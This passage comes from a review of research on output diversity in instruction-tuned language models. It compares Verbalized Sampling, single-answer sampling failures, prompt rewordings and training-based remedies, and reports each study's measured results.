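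Their proof shows that a list with probabilities can express the base model's distribution if it includes every possible response with the right probability. It doesn't show that a trained model has learned those probabilities or would output them. It also gives no reason to expect that adding probabilities would make the jokes more varied. In the creative writing tests, the researchers counted every response on the lists and didn't use the stated probabilities to choose among them.

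A simpler explanation for much of the gain is that the model can see what it has already written. One of the conditions in Zhang and colleagues' study tests this. They asked for one response at a time in the same conversation, so the earlier responses remained visible. Jokes were as varied as in a plain list, at 57.6%. Poems and stories showed only about half of the list's gain, so the list format seems to help in other ways too.

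The best support for Zhang and colleagues' explanation comes from asking models to name every US state and give each a probability. Averaged over ten trials, the probabilities were close to the states' frequencies in RedPajama, with a KL divergence of 0.12 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.13 for GPT-4.1. A plain list, which names each state once, had a divergence of 0.44. But a model could also match the frequencies by estimating how often people mention each state, without recovering anything from its base model. RedPajama is only a stand-in for the models' training text, and Zhang and colleagues call the test a proof of concept. For a user who wants every state to be equally likely, the plain list would be better.

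### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

A model that can state a distribution may still fail to follow it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o a distribution to follow and asked it for a single answer 200 times. When told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A every time. When told to choose evenly among the numbers 1 to 5, it gave the same number in 94.3% of calls.

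With another prompt, the model had to answer 1 half the time and 5 half the time, and never 2, 3 or 4. It always answered 1. Scoring these answers one at a time would have found no error, because each answer was allowed and the missing even split shows up only across a group of answers.

Raising the temperature would not have fixed this. For some prompts, the log-probabilities of the top two answers differed by more than 14. A 70:30 split between them would require a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI allows at most 2.

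The researchers then compared ten prompts, measuring error as the share of probability that would have to move to match the target. Eight prompts asked for one answer at a time, some with detailed instructions for choosing at random, and had average errors of 0.43 to 0.52. The other two asked the model to describe the distribution, either as a list of example answers or as probabilities, and both had an error of 0.03. A plain list can therefore express unequal probabilities by repeating items, so Zhang and colleagues' claim that plain lists give at best a uniform distribution applies only when every item must be different.

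This is weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because the prompt had already stated the distribution that the model described. A test on 100 questions from Pew opinion surveys is more convincing. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o play 100 people, each described by six demographic facts, and collected one answer per person. The error against the real survey was 0.46, compared with 0.22 when they asked the model once for the population's answers as percentages. Even on the 25 questions where the model's percentages were worst, their error was 0.34, while the error of the simulated people's answers was 0.49.

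When choosing among a few short options, an application can ask the model for probabilities and let an ordinary program make the random draw. This is less useful for stories, because the model has to write every story the program might pick.

For simulations that need a separate answer from each person, Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the personal description. This reduced the survey error from 0.46 to 0.36. Changing only spacing, punctuation and opening words had no effect.

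### Rewording a request for one response

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether a different prompt could increase variety when each request still asked for only one response. They used the same metaphor topics and models as in their clustering tests and tried five new wordings chosen in advance. In one, they told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and in another, they told it to consider what most language models would write and then do something else. They collected 50 responses for every combination of topic, wording and model.

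All five wordings increased variety on most embedding measures. The poet wording raised effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which the embeddings spread, from 17.4 to 28.9 within a model and from 43.7 to 120.2 across all models. Longer responses can't explain the increase, because the wording with the largest gain produced the shortest responses.

The gain in the variety of ideas was less clear. A language model labelled the main idea of each response in a sample. Among the responses it could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 0.48 to 0.34 or 0.35 under the two strongest wordings. But the share of responses it could not classify rose from 0.20 to between 0.39 and 0.45, and these might contain original ideas or no clear idea.

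The effective number of ideas rose from 3.34 to about 4, but the increase was not statistically significant. The lowest p-value was 0.39, which corresponds to a rise for eight topics and a fall for four. Twelve topics are too few to rule out a modest real increase. The experiment also didn't measure the quality of the new metaphors.

### Prompting or training?

Jiang and colleagues originally based their case for a remedy in training on the failure of min-p sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p was a poor test. When they reanalysed the human ratings that min-p's developers had released, they found no gain in variety over ordinary sampling.

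Verbalized Sampling is stronger evidence than the rewordings that prompting can help. The rewordings helped mainly on embedding measures, while annotators noticed the difference with Verbalized Sampling, which also increased the number of different correct answers. On 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, 100 separate requests produced 10% of the answers on average. The same number of responses produced 64% when they came from plain lists and 67% when the lists included probabilities. Precision fell only from 100% to 96%.

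Showing that prompting is enough would take more evidence that the extra variety is in ideas as well as wording, that the responses stay good, and that different users get different lists. Zhang and colleagues' variety scores don't settle the last point, because they combine differences within a list with differences between lists. Prompting also works only if the model follows the request, which the one-sided models in Dierking and colleagues' experiment often failed to do.

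Jiang and colleagues wanted a solution that doesn't require users to do anything. A company can provide one by adding the instruction to its system prompt, or by requesting five responses and showing one at random. But the second method requires generating roughly five times as much text.

The case for training relies partly on measurements of repeated single answers. In the OLMo 2 models, Jang and colleagues found that the average error in following a stated distribution rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after imitation, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. The Olmo 3 study also found that most variety disappeared during post-training. Jang and colleagues conclude that a lasting fix probably belongs in the training objective, and suggest rewarding groups of responses. They didn't test this, and other methods might also solve a problem that training caused.

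To show that training must change, supporters of that view would need to compare the new training with a good prompt on the same measure. Puri and colleagues' diagnosis experiment comes close. It compared a model trained to write lists with one that was only prompted for them. Training helped more than prompting did, but the task had a known set of correct answers. For café names, the equivalent test would have owners choose from slates produced by each method and report how satisfied they were with the name they picked.
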